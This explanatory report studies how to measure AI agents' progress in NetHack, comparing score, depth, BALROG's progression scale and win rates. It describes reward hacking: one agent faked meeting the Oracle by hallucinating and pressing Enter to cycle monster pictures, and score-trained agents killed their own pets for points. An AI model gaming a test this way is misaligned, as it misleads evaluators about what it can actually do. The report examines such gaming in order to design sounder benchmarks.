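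Waiting for the right picture would normally be dangerous. NetHack has roughly 385 kinds of monster, so if each is equally likely to appear, the agent needs about 267 changes of picture for an even chance of seeing the Oracle. The hallucination lasts only about 200 turns, and a weak character is unlikely to survive that long beside a hostile monster. The agent avoided this danger by pressing Enter over and over, which changes the pictures without making game time pass, so the monster could not attack.

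#### Why it happened

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce unwanted behaviour together. Agents trained only on the message reward explored and played cautiously, and those trained only on the task reward did not discover the trick.

That describes the results correctly, but it makes the task reward look slightly better than it is. Any agent that hallucinated an Oracle would have passed the check. The agents trained on the task reward alone were probably just too weak to find the trick, since they would have had to survive for a long time, kill a particular monster and eat it before receiving any reward. Dharna and colleagues report a similar explanation, that the message reward made the agent better at searching and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game. If this is right, a landmark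 test may have worked well for years only because no agent was capable enough to exploit it.

A small change in the instructions to Llama 2 also affected whether the agent cheated. The researchers kept nearly the same meaning but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked for comments on uncertainty. The agent trained on the resulting preferences went downstairs and looked for the real Oracle. On the score task, the two sets of instructions gave similar results. Nobody could have predicted from the wording which agent would cheat, and a success rate alone would not have shown which one did.

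#### Checking the true state of the game

A second version of the task counted success only if the character was not hallucinating. The agent still found the Oracle in some games, though less often than before, so it could learn something like the intended behaviour when the easier option was removed.

This fix blocks one known trick. A more general fix is to check the game's internal records for which monster is really next to the character and which level the character is on. It also helps to count arrival on the Oracle's level, as Klissarov and colleagues later did for MaestroMotif, because hallucinating does not move a character to another level.

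Reading the internal records takes some engineering, since the NLE normally gives out only what a player could see. Researchers also can't apply such a check to old games if they kept only screen recordings. Success rates under the new rule are not comparable with earlier ones, which gives researchers a reason to keep the faulty test. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, kept the original Oracle task. They noted that agents could cheat on it but argued that it was still a hard problem with a very rare reward. That is a fair reason to use it for comparing training methods, because finding and eating a yellow mold is also hard to learn, but success on it is not good evidence that an agent can reach the Oracle.

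### Diving

An agent can pass a depth test by diving, which means rushing down with a weak character and dying at the target depth. The test result is correct, because the character did reach that depth. The Claude agent that died on dungeon level 11 at experience level 1 would have passed a test of reaching dungeon level 10. It got 500 of its 576 points for depth.

Klissarov and colleagues saw a milder form of this in agents trained on the in-game score. Attracted by the points for new levels and the gold there, these agents went down before they had enough experience to handle the monsters. They also killed their own pets in 99.4% of games. Killing the pet earned points and stopped it from taking later kills, but left the character without an ally. Agents trained only on the message reward killed their pets in 33.4% of games, killed more monsters overall and lived longer.

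Many other agents with high scores stayed near the entrance, but training on the score produced divers here because these agents were weak, and a weak character scores more by going down. D'Oro writes that agents trained on the score usually have a strong incentive to descend as far as they can. "Usually" seems too strong, since the agent that Wołczyk and colleagues trained from scratch on the score hardly ever left level 1.

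For an agent called the Descender, the same researchers told Llama 2 to prefer going down and never to prefer fighting for points or collecting gold. For another, the Monster Slayer, they asked it to favor combat and discouraged going down. They compared both with an agent trained without such preferences.

| Agent | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Descender | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
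| Monster Slayer | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

Asking for fights changed behaviour much more than asking for depth, probably because monsters come to the character on any level, whereas each descent requires finding another staircase. Many of the messages the Descender was rewarded for were about doors and hidden passages, so its reward may have encouraged searching as much as hurrying. The researchers did not report how long the Descender survived, so we don't know whether going deeper shortened its games. Zheng and colleagues also steered agents with instructions, but only toward gold or combat, and both sets of instructions discouraged descending.

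#### When diving works

A simple calculation shows which landmarks are easiest to reach without the skill they stand for. Suppose an agent that heads straight down has an 80% chance of getting through each level to the next. Another agent builds up its character first, which raises the chance to 95% per level, but half the time the character dies before it starts descending. These numbers are invented, and real levels get more dangerous with depth.

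| Target | Descents needed | Diver succeeds | Prepared agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5, the shallowest place for the Oracle | 4 | 41% | 41% |
| Level 9, the deepest place for the Oracle | 8 | 17% | 33% |
| Level 25, the shallowest place for the Castle | 24 | 0.5% | 15% |

A test at level 5 does not distinguish the two agents, although the prepared agent is about 30 times as likely to reach the Castle. If preparation were slightly more dangerous, the diver would score higher on it. Deeper landmarks would largely solve the problem, but most agents before 2026 would have scored zero on them.

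#### Requiring survival

In the Oracle and staircase tasks, the game normally ended when the agent reached the goal. An agent trained this way gets no extra reward for arriving in good condition, because nothing after that point affects its reward.

A designer could instead count an arrival only if the character survives another 300 turns at that depth or deeper. A character with a 1 in 100 chance of dying each turn would pass this part of the test 5% of the time, while one with a 1 in 1,000 chance would pass 74% of the time, so the rule separates weak characters from stronger ones quite well.

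The designer would have to measure the waiting period in game turns, not keystrokes. Otherwise an agent could get through it by pressing keys that take no game time, much as the hallucinating agent did with Enter. One of MaestroMotif's composite tasks requires the agent to survive for another 300 steps, and an agent might be able to get through those steps the same way.

The rule makes every test game longer and fails some good agents that were unlucky after arriving. It also brings back some of the incentive to be cautious, because an agent that waits in a quiet corner of level 6 will do better than one that keeps going and dies on level 8. A shorter waiting period reduces this problem but catches fewer divers.

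#### Requiring preparation

Another option is to count an arrival only if the character has already met some condition, such as reaching experience level 8. The Claude agent on level 11 would then have failed.

This version of the test would reward AutoAscend's strategy of waiting on the first level and encourage other agents to copy it. It would also fail expert players who keep their experience level low on purpose. Designers who want to discourage waiting on early levels should probably avoid this version.

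Requiring a second landmark, as the Discovery Hunger task does, is less restrictive because the agent can choose how to prepare for the longer journey. However, weak agents will nearly always fail.

Researchers working with language models can also tell the agent to be careful. *PRO-LONG* (2026), which studies programmatic memory for such agents, includes instructions that death ends the run, that digging near hostile monsters is dangerous, and that progress may require returning from a side branch to the main dungeon. This advice is easy to give and may well prevent some dives. But a reckless agent that ignores it can still pass a test of depth, and when an agent does well, part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the advice.

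### Arriving by luck

Some characters go deeper without meaning to. Trap doors start out hidden and can appear on any dungeon level where characters can dig through the floor, according to NetHack Wiki's *Trap door*. Holes work in a similar way. A character who steps on a hole normally has a 20% chance of escaping it, and otherwise falls n levels with probability

3 × 4^(−n)

According to NetHackWiki, a fall has a 75% chance of taking the character down one level, a 19% chance of two and a 5% chance of three. The average is 1.33 levels. A character on level 1 would land on level 5 or deeper in only one of 64 falls, so a single fall rarely turns a hopeless game into a successful one. More often it saves the agent from having to find one or two staircases.

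Luck can also count against an agent. By the same formula, one in four falls that get as far as the Oracle's level continue past it. If the test counts only arrival on that level, an agent that falls past it fails unless it climbs back, even though it went deeper than required.

Landmarks on side branches are harder to reach by falling. With one exception far below the Oracle, a falling character stays in its current branch, so it has to find the staircase to get from the main dungeon into the Gnomish Mines. Once it is in the Mines, falls can help it reach Minetown, but they can't help it reach Sokoban, which lies upward.

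#### Testing over many games

Testing each agent in many random dungeons reduces the effect of luck. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 14 percentage points after 10 games and 1.4 points after 1,000. With 10 games, a few lucky falls to deeper levels could easily put a weaker agent first.

This is practical for small trained networks, which can play very quickly, but expensive for agents that run on large language models. *Agent Plasticity* reports 2,460 games by six agents, each game limited to two hours of active play. That is up to 4,920 hours of play, but only ten games per agent at each of 41 stages of learning. All six agents played the same ten dungeons at each stage, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But the dungeons changed from stage to stage, so an agent's apparent improvement may partly reflect easier dungeons.

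Running more games doesn't prevent cheating or diving. Running a thousand games would have given a more precise estimate of the hallucinating agent's success rate, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent had never met the Oracle.

### Opposite errors

Ranking by score tends to favour agents that are too cautious, and ranking by depth favours agents that are too reckless. The kickstarted Monks that Wołczyk and colleagues trained averaged 10,588 points and dungeon level 2.66, while the Claude agent's game ended with 576 points on level 11. A single game is not a fair comparison with an average, but the two measures rank these results in opposite order, and neither result was close to a win.

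The score is most misleading for agents that can survive for a long time near the entrance but can't safely go deeper, while depth is most misleading for weak agents when the target is nearby, because they have a reasonable chance of reaching it in a quick dash.

Causes of death can help distinguish camping from diving. As the agents trained by Küttler and colleagues learned to descend and fight, starvation and traps became less prominent causes of death, and more characters died in combat. By contrast, Hambro and colleagues found that starvation was very common among agents in the 2021 contest that stayed on the upper levels. An agent that often starves on level 1 is probably camping, while one that usually dies in a fight at a low experience level, soon after reaching a new depth, is probably diving.

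These details are easy to record. Zheng and colleagues reported experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored separately for some of their agents, which makes either habit easier to spot. To rank agents by these separate figures, though, someone must decide how much each should count. The BALROG benchmark's designers used records of human games to decide this, according to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*.

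## Scales that turn landmarks and depth into one number

To rank agents on a single scale, designers have to decide how much each step toward a win is worth. They have tried counting achievements, using the records of human players, and writing lists of steps by hand.

### Achievements and trophies

Human players have long competed on more than the score. Thacker (2026), in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, calls Junethack the annual NetHack tournament. It awards trophies for particular feats, and many of them match achievements that NetHack itself records for each game. In version 3.6, which the NLE runs, these include:

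| Achievement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Mines' End luckstone | Reach the bottom of the Gnomish Mines and pick up one particular stone |
| Sokoban | Solve all four levels of boulder puzzles and take the prize at the top |
| Medusa | Kill her |
| Gehennom | Enter the region below the Castle |
| Invocation | Collect three special items and use them to open the way to the lowest level |
| Amulet | Pick up the Amulet of Yendor |
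| Ascension | Offer the Amulet on the right altar |

A character can earn each achievement only once, and killing gnomes earns none of them. This is probably why the organisers of the 2021 contest suggested replacing the score with achievements.

The achievements in NetHack 3.6 are too hard to be useful for comparing weak agents. The kickstarted Monk that Wołczyk and colleagues trained filled one Sokoban pit in every 25 games, so it was far from finishing all four Sokoban levels. Nearly all the agents described so far would have tied at zero. The next version of NetHack adds easier achievements, such as entering the Mines and consulting the Oracle, but the NLE does not run it.

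A plain count also treats all achievements as equal. A character who has finished Sokoban and found the luckstone has two, while one who slipped past Medusa without killing her and entered Gehennom has only one, despite being much further along the route to the Amulet. The achievements therefore need weights, which are hard to set without some evidence about which achievements bring a player closer to winning.

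### How BALROG uses human games

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) took that evidence from human players. The benchmark tests language models on six games, of which NetHack is the hardest, and reports each result on a scale from 0 to 100.

BALROG's stated reason for dropping NetHack's own score is that people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. That range shows that the score is bad at comparing wins, but not that it is bad at comparing agents that die early, which is what BALROG needed to do. For the more general claim that the score does not reflect progress, BALROG cites the fine-tuning study by Wołczyk and colleagues, which shares three authors with BALROG and gives a mixed assessment of the score. The case for replacing the score is good, but the evidence about camping on early levels supports it better than the range of winning scores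 does.

To build the new scale, Paglieri and colleagues used *Dungeons and Data*, the collection of human games by Hambro and colleagues. For each game they noted the dungeon levels and experience levels that the player reached and whether the player won. They then estimated the chance of winning for a player who has reached a given level:

p(level) = games that reached the level and ended in a win ÷ games that reached the level

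This gives one curve for dungeon level and another for experience level. Paglieri and colleagues set the starting point, level 1 on both, to 0% and a win to 100%. An agent's result, which they call progression, is the higher of its two values. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* writes this as

progression = max(p_D(d), p_X(x))

where d is the deepest dungeon level and x the highest experience level that the agent reached in the game.

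#### What the percentages mean

For dungeon level, the formula has a simple consequence. Everyone who wins has to reach at least dungeon level 45, so every winner is among the players who reached level 5, level 10 and level 15. The number of wins on top of the fraction is therefore the same at all of these depths, and only the number of games underneath changes:

p_D(d) = total wins ÷ games that reached level d

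So the scale measures how rare it is for people to get that far. About 1.5% of the games in the collection were wins, and dividing that by a depth's progression value gives the share of human games that reached it. About half of the games reached a depth with a value of 3%, and about 5% reached one with a value of 30%. The same conversion works only roughly for experience level, because a few experts win at a low one.

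This also means that results of 1% or 2% are very close to the bottom of the scale. The same method gives a person who has just started a game about a 1.5% chance of winning, which would be their score if Paglieri and colleagues had not set the start to zero.

### A camper and a diver

Cupial's *NetHack Progression Metric*, which documents the code for the scale, gives the example of a character on dungeon level 15 and at experience level 12. The character gets 30% for depth and 33% for experience, so its progression is 33%. These figures may be only illustrative, but they are enough to show how the rule treats different characters. The points in the last column count only depth and the experience needed to reach the experience level, assuming all that experience came from kills.

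| Character | Dungeon level | Experience level | Progression | In-game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camper | 1 | 12 | max(0%, 33%) = 33% | 80,000 |
| Diver | 15 | 1 | max(30%, 0%) = 30% | 700 |
| Strong explorer | 15 | 12 | max(30%, 33%) = 33% | 80,700 |

The camper's score is more than 100 times the diver's. BALROG rates them almost equally, which seems much more sensible because neither is in a good position to win.

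The third row is more of a problem because the explorer, which is as strong as the camper and has also gone down 14 levels, gets the same result. This rule gives an agent no credit for improving its weaker measure, even though a player needs both strength and depth to win. Sokoban's levels lead upward, so they count only through the experience a character gains there.

### Whether experience level lets camping back in

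It does, though with a strong brake on it. Kills raise a character's experience level wherever they happen, but up to level 10 each new experience level takes twice as many experience points as the last. A character with E points is at about level

1 + log₂(E ÷ 10)

rounded down. Since kills add 4E to the score, half of BALROG's scale depends on roughly the logarithm of the points that make up most of the score. Doubling those points raises the experience level by one.

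A character that has just reached experience level 8 has to kill 183 gnomes to reach level 9. Getting from level 11 to level 12 takes more than 1,400. After a while, an agent will therefore raise its progression more by looking for stronger monsters further down. But staying on early dungeon levels until experience level 8, as AutoAscend did, is still quite practical, and the scale gives full credit for it.

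Limiting the length of a game also helps. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, games normally end after 5,000 steps, or after 150 steps without progress. That is too short for an agent to reach experience level 12 by killing gnomes.

That study also provides a real test, because it reports score, progression and dungeon level for the same agents. Some agents chose among 78 skills, which were short programs written for the study to do things like explore a level, fight or put on armour. Others had to give NetHack's basic commands one at a time. Some of the agents were also trained by reinforcement learning, with the increase in score as the reward. The table shows the averages for Qwen 3.5 4B, a small language model.

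| Agent | Score | Progression | Deepest dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic commands, untrained | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Skills, untrained | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Basic commands, trained on score | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Skills, trained on score | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |
| Skills, trained on a stronger model's games and then on score | 1,016 | 5.25% | 5.86 |

Score and progression rank the five agents in the same order, but depth ranks them differently. The agent trained with basic commands stayed almost a full dungeon level shallower than the untrained agent with skills, yet its progression was better. The most likely explanation is that it gained experience levels by fighting near the entrance. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the corresponding two agents had almost the same progression, 1.54% and 1.59%, although one went a full dungeon level deeper.

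Among the weak agents compared here, BALROG's scale can still rank some that camp on early levels above some that explore, though the differences are small. Anyone who uses progression instead of the score should probably also report dungeon level, as this study does.

In the score's favor, the table also shows that agents trained on it with ready-made skills reached dungeon level 5.5 or deeper on average. They were probably weak enough to score more by descending than by staying, and they could descend with a single command.

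#### Other ways to combine the two

Taking the lower of the two values would give both the camper and the diver 0%, which would remove the reward for either habit. But it would be too harsh on players who deliberately keep their experience level low, and it would give the same score to an agent on dungeon level 2 and one on level 15 if both were at experience level 1.

A better option would be to estimate the chance of winning from dungeon level and experience level together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 human games reach dungeon level 15. In 900 of them the character is well prepared, and 297 of those end in wins. In the other 100 the character has dived, and 3 of those end in wins. BALROG's method gives a diver the overall win rate of 30%, while an estimate for characters like the diver would be 3%. However, some combinations of levels hardly occur in human play, so there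 would be little data on them. For example, few people reach experience level 12 without leaving the first floor.

In *Learning About Progress from Experts*, Bruce et al. (2023) trained a model on recordings of expert NetHack games to produce a number that rises as a game advances, so they didn't have to choose the measurements themselves. They used this number to guide agents' exploration on tasks with rare rewards. A learned measure can take account of equipment and anything else on the screen, but it is harder to inspect. An agent trained on it might also find situations that the model rates highly for the wrong reasons, as an agent did with the hallucinated Oracle.

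### Whether human odds apply to machines

Human players' odds of winning rise with depth because a person who reaches dungeon level 10 has usually needed a good deal of skill to get there and will keep using it. An agent can reach the same level by falling through trap doors or digging, and its chance of winning from there may be close to zero. The human odds also come from players of every role, while *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tested only Valkyries, which have an easier start than most roles.

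Such a scale could also underestimate an agent, because a program that never gets bored or careless might do better from a given point than the average person on a public server. But the evidence from agents so far points to overestimation. AutoAscend took many characters past experience level 8 but didn't win with any of them in the 2021 contest.

Progression is still useful for ranking agents, but it shouldn't be read as an agent's chance of winning. The data can support the claim that a game went as far as the best 7% of human games, but not the claim that the agent had a 21% chance of winning.

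Training on the scale, which Cupial's code allows, would give a weak agent good reason to dive if it is unlikely to survive long enough to gain experience. Progression depends on the highest levels reached at any point in the game, so the agent keeps what it has earned when it dies.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

In the first tests, Paglieri and colleagues had 13 language models play five games of NetHack each from text. Seven models averaged 0%, and the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%. GPT-4o averaged 0.37% with a standard error of 0.37 points, according to *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page of BALROG's documentation. With five games, the mean and standard error are equal when exactly one game scores above zero, so GPT-4o must have had one game worth about 1.85%.

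Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. By the same reasoning, that game was worth about 2.4%, which means that around 60% of human games got at least as far. Many of the models' games ended very early, often because the model walked up the staircase on the first level, which leaves the dungeon and ends the game. When the researchers asked about this move in a separate conversation, the models correctly described it as fatal.

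BALROG's public leaderboard, which Paglieri and colleagues update weekly, has since added results for newer models. Its main figure is the average over all six games. If the games count equally, a model that improves from 0% to 20% on NetHack raises its average by only about 3 points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarizes results from the same leaderboard in *BALROG*, so its figures are not a separate test.

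*PRO-LONG* reports that the best NetHack game the leaderboard had released by late 2026 scored 20.61%. It was one of five games by GPT-6 Astra. An agent running on the same model won the game in September, but the leaderboard's standard agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools, so its results depend heavily on that setup as well as on the model.

Studies of language-model agents in 2026 have not settled on one measure:

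| Source | What it reports for NetHack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG leaderboard | Progression | 20.61% in GPT-6 Astra's best game |
| *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* | Score, progression and dungeon level | 318 points, 1.98% and level 2.88, averaged over 14 models with skills |
| *PRO-LONG* | Progression, usually the best of several games | 24.5% for GPT-5.6, best of five games, averaged over ten runs |
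| *Agent Plasticity* | In-game score, in its example games | 576 and 25,822 points for Claude Opus 5.5 |

The main result of *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* hardly depends on the choice of measure. Before any training, giving the 14 models skills in place of basic commands multiplied the average score by 3.8, progression by 2.9 and dungeon level by 2.4.

The choice matters more for the two games in *Agent Plasticity*. The first is the dive to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1. In the second, after more practice, the same agent had a character with up to 94 hit points, waited until it was in serious trouble before praying, and scored 45 times as high. The improvement would look far smaller on BALROG's scale, because few human games reach level 11, so the dive would already have earned a respectable result. Here the score better reflects how much the agent had learned.

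#### PRO-LONG

*PRO-LONG*, first released in July 2026, is a study of memory. Fox, Wang and colleagues at Duke University had a program keep a file of everything the agent saw and did, which the agent could search with code. The comparison agent had no such file but could write notes for itself. Each agent played "lifetimes" of five games in a row, with up to 20,000 actions per game, and could use what it remembered from earlier games in the same lifetime.

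| Average of the best game in each lifetime | With the full log | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 10 lifetimes | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3, 15 lifetimes | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log clearly helped. The percentages themselves need more care, for two reasons.

All five games in a lifetime took place in the same dungeon, so an agent that died on level 6 could look up where the stairs had been and go straight to them next time. This is a fair test of memory, but NetHack normally gives a player a new dungeon after every death. The study's highest result, 40.8%, came from such a lifetime. The best first game, when the agent had no earlier games to draw on, reached 25.66%.

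Reporting the best of five games also raises the figure, even if the agent learns nothing between them. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of scoring 20% in a game and otherwise scores 2%. Its average for a single game is 3.8%, but the average of its best game in five is 9.4%. The comparison between the two agents in the study is sound because both had five attempts at the same dungeon. Comparing PRO-LONG's 25.66% with GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% is less fair, because PRO-LONG's figure is the best of at least ten first games and GPT-6 Astra's is the best of five.

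These results also allow a rough check on the human odds. If the best games in GPT-5.6's ten lifetimes had an average 24.5% chance of ending in a win, the chance of seeing no wins would be at most 0.755^10, or about 6%. We know there were no wins because a win would have counted as 100%. Ten games are too few to prove much, and the limit on actions may have cut some short, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that agents at a given level are further from winning than people are.

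### Scales for other games

Designers of benchmarks for other games have mostly written their lists of steps by hand. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 25 text adventures from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. These games award points, but Phan and colleagues call the points a weak measure of progress because the games' designers often used them to encourage exploration or replay.

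Phan and colleagues instead marked the puzzles and events that a player must get through to finish each game. An agent's result is the highest percentage of these checkpoints that it completes, averaged over the 25 games. GPT-5 reached 37.8% without help and 70.0% with the official hint booklets. The researchers also plotted the checkpoints beside the games' own points and found that the checkpoints better reflect how much of a game an agent has completed.

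*Playing With AI* (2026) tests chatbots on the text adventure Zork I and still uses the game's own score as a rough indicator of progress. This is easier to defend than it would be in NetHack. Zork I has a maximum of 350 points and takes points away when the player goes backward, so an agent cannot keep raising its total by repeating something easy. A game's own score can be a tolerable measure if the designer built the scoring around finishing the game.

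The checkpoint method would be hard to transfer to NetHack because almost nothing in the first 20 levels is strictly necessary except going downstairs. Weak agents would be unable to reach nearly all the entries on a list of necessary steps, which is also the problem with the achievements. BALROG's curves at least rise a little with every level.

Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, has a more natural sequence of steps. Players can finish it by killing the Ender Dragon, and to reach the dragon they need materials that they can collect only with earlier tools. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents at Google DeepMind killed the dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. It lists thirteen steps from bare hands to the dragon, with the time the team first reached each one.

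This is a record of one run, and Faldor and colleagues do not turn it into a score. The times show how unequal the steps are. The team lit a portal to the Nether, a dangerous second world, after 1 hour and 42 minutes. It opened the portal to the dragon's world after 13 hours and 17 minutes. Killing the dragon took the remaining 14 hours, during which the dragon killed the agents 69 times. A scale that weighted each step equally would have shown the team as nearly finished when it opened the dragon's portal, although less than half of the run's time had passed.

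The agents died 605 times and each time resumed play in the same world. In NetHack, any of those deaths would have ended the game, so an agent's place on such a list depends much more on avoiding a single fatal mistake.

*EviCraft* (2026) divides Minecraft into 22 milestones, each with a point value, and an agent's score is the value of the highest one it reaches. Holding an eye of ender, an item that helps players find the dragon, is worth 280 points. As in BALROG, collecting more of the easy milestones adds nothing. An agent that skips a step, for example by finding an item in a village chest, still gets full credit, so luck has some effect on the score. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) adds 14 milestones for the dragon to those for mining a diamond, and notes that agents need not complete them strictly in order.

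An agent that is halfway along one of these lists may be a third or two thirds of the way along another. BALROG avoids hand-picked steps and values, which was possible only because tens of thousands of people had already played NetHack on a server that kept records.

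## What to measure once agents can win the game

On September 21, 2026, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on its third attempt. It played a dwarven Valkyrie in version 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server, and won after 37,140 turns. Kenny, who ran the experiment, had believed in January that a language model could win only with a meticulously handmade harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its commands. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny didn't read the code.

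The harness showed the agent the terminal screen with some added structure and let it send several actions at once. Helper programs did the tedious parts. The agent kept its memory in files and could consult outside information, including the game's source code.

GPT-6 Astra's win was fairly quick by human standards. According to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, most first wins take 50,000 to 100,000 turns, though careful players who have read up on the game can finish in under 50,000 with most roles. Astra's win took only about 50% more turns than the kickstarted Monks of Wołczyk and colleagues survived on average, and those Monks stayed mostly near the entrance.

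### Earlier wins by bots

NetHackWiki's *Bot* dates the first win by a program to January 25, 2015, when a bot built on BotHack ascended on a public server. BotHack's programmer, krajj7, says in *BotHack* that it does not rely on any changes to the game, but the win still depended on black pudding farming.

SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by a very different method, which its makers, Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues, explain in *SWAGGINZZZ*. NetHack's random numbers followed from one of about 4.3 billion starting values, so anyone who knew the value could predict them. The team worked as follows:

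1. They built a database of about 100 gigabytes that linked a Tourist's starting possessions and attributes to the starting value. They chose the Tourist because it begins with so many random items.
2. When a game began on the public server, they looked up its value and ran an identical game on their own computer.
3. A person played the first six minutes to find a suitable fountain, which can grant wishes.
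4. The bot divided the rest of the game into phases, such as getting one wish. If it failed a phase in the copy, it moved the random numbers along by one and tried again.
5. When an attempt succeeded, the bot kept those moves and went on to the next phase.

The character advanced the random number generator by walking into a wall, which took no game time. The bot won in 7 minutes and 15 seconds and only 2,087 turns. It had failed a great many times in its private copy of the game, although its run on the server looked like a single life.

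The team had also planned to set the record for the highest score. They write that this would not have been very difficult, since the bot could have made 2,000 wishes for valuable gems in about 700 turns. They dropped the idea because it seemed a waste of the server's resources. A record would have shown only that the bot had delayed winning to collect points.

### Winning by search

In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues at Antithesis, a software-testing company, reported that their system could find a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. A seed is a starting value that fixes the dungeon and the game's other random events. The median time on solved seeds was under two minutes. The company combined its search system with AI agents, which could partly describe how to play and leave the search to fill in the rest.

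Wilson, one of the company's founders, writes that a deterministic system, in which the same inputs always produce the same run, is "the bare minimum you need to beat NetHack". Determinism lets a search return to a position it has already reached and try something else from there. It also avoids the problem that made Go-Explore fail, because the search can work on one dungeon indefinitely and does not have to transfer the path to another.

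A player who can go back to an earlier point in the game is much more likely to win. Suppose a game has 20 dangerous stages and a player has a 50% chance of surviving each one. With a single life, the chance of winning is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A player who can return to the start of the current stage needs an average of two tries per stage, or 40 in all. The example simplifies real searches, where an early mistake can make a later stage impossible, but it shows how a player with almost no chance of winning an ordinary game could still find a winning path quickly.

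The figure of nearly 80% therefore measures how often the system's search finds at least one winning path in a given time, and it would probably rise with more time or more computers. It can't be compared with the share of games an agent wins when every death is final.

The result still suits the company's own purpose, because a software tester wants to find a sequence of inputs that leads to a rare event, no matter how many attempts fail first. The search also works on many seeds, whereas GPT-6 Astra won in one dungeon. Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI as narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and "beginner-friendly" roles. That reasonably describes a Valkyrie's win on the third attempt, but it doesn't fit SWAGGINZZZ, which won as a Tourist.

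### How little one win says

For an agent that plays ordinary games, the natural measure is its win rate, the share of games it wins in dungeons it has not seen before. GPT-6 Astra won one game in three, but its true win rate could be very different from 33%. If it wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of two losses followed by a win is

(1 − p)² × p

| True win rate | Chance of losing twice and then winning |
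|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 8.1% |
| 33% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 3.2% |

A win rate of 33% fits the three results best, but 10% and 50% fit nearly as well. A 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8%, where an agent has only a 2.5% chance of winning within three games, to 84%, where it has only a 2.5% chance of losing the first two. The interval includes 1.5%, the win rate in the collection of human games by Hambro and colleagues, so three results aren't enough to establish that the agent wins more often than the average player on a public server.

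Kenny's account gives some reason to think the rate is not near the bottom of the range, because the agent also came close to winning its first game. But people are more likely to hear about an agent that wins. If 50 people each let an agent play three games, and every agent has a 1% chance of winning each game, there is a 78% chance that at least one person will have a win to report.

An agent that keeps files and writes its own tools may also improve between games. If it does, no single win rate describes all three attempts. Researchers would have to freeze the files and tools before a test, or report how the win rate changes as the agent gains experience.

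#### How many games are enough

We can learn more about an agent's win rate from a long run of losses than from a single win. If an agent loses n games in a row, we can be 95% confident that its win rate is below about 3/n. For an agent that played all 4,096 test games in the 2021 contest without winning, that limit is about 0.07%.

Küttler and colleagues proposed calling NetHack solved when an agent wins ten games in a row with random characters. This test is demanding, since an agent that wins 90% of its games has only a 35% chance of passing on the first try. An agent that does pass probably has a win rate of at least 74%. But the ten games must be fixed in advance, because an agent that wins half its games and keeps playing will win ten in a row after about 2,000 games on average.

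Comparing two good agents can take hundreds of games. If one wins 50% of its games and the other 40%, each needs to play about 400 to detect the difference reliably. With 100 games each, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the weaker agent could still come out ahead.

People have shown that frequent wins are possible. The player 78291 won 52 games in July 2007 and 234 that year, according to NetHackWiki's *Notable players*. These counts don't include losses, but an agent would have to win repeatedly to match them.

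### Weak roles and harder ways to win

A win rate also depends on which characters the agent plays. The dwarven Valkyrie is about the easiest choice. Luxidream, in *How to win really fast*, calls the character's starting attributes "virtually unequaled".

Suppose an agent wins 60% of its games as a Valkyrie and 5% with each of the other twelve roles. Its win rate with randomly chosen roles would be about 9%. Neither number describes the agent well, so researchers should report the rate for each role. Playing 100 games with each of the thirteen roles takes 1,300 games. If that is too many, researchers can test one strong role, one middling role and a weak one such as the Tourist, as long as they choose the roles before seeing any results.

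Competitions between people already reward winning with a variety of characters. NetHackWiki's *The November NetHack Tournament* lists trophies for winning with every role, every race and every starting alignment. An agent that could win only with a routine suited to a Valkyrie would have much more trouble earning these trophies than winning ten more games as a Valkyrie.

Players also make the game harder by following voluntary restrictions called conducts. A pacifist, for example, never kills a monster directly, and a nudist never wears armour. The tournament rules in Hardfought's *General Rules* give each conduct a multiplier and award a bonus of

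50 × (product of the multipliers − 1)

A pacifist win has a multiplier of 1.6, so it earns 50 × (1.6 − 1) = 30 points. A vegan nudist win has multipliers of 1.3 and 1.6, so it earns 50 × (1.3 × 1.6 − 1) = 54 points. NetHack's own score would usually rank a pacifist's win very low. The multipliers reflect the organisers' judgement of how hard each conduct is for people, and the order of difficulty might be different for a program. For example, a restriction that people avoid mainly because it is tedious may not be hard for a program.

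### Turns, cost and permitted help

Among agents that win about equally often, the number of turns can show which plays more efficiently. Counting turns also penalises camping, because every turn spent waiting on level 1 adds to the total. But a ranking should compare win rates first. If researchers ranked agents only by their average turns in won games, an agent that won 10% of its games in 20,000 turns would place above one that won 60% in 40,000.

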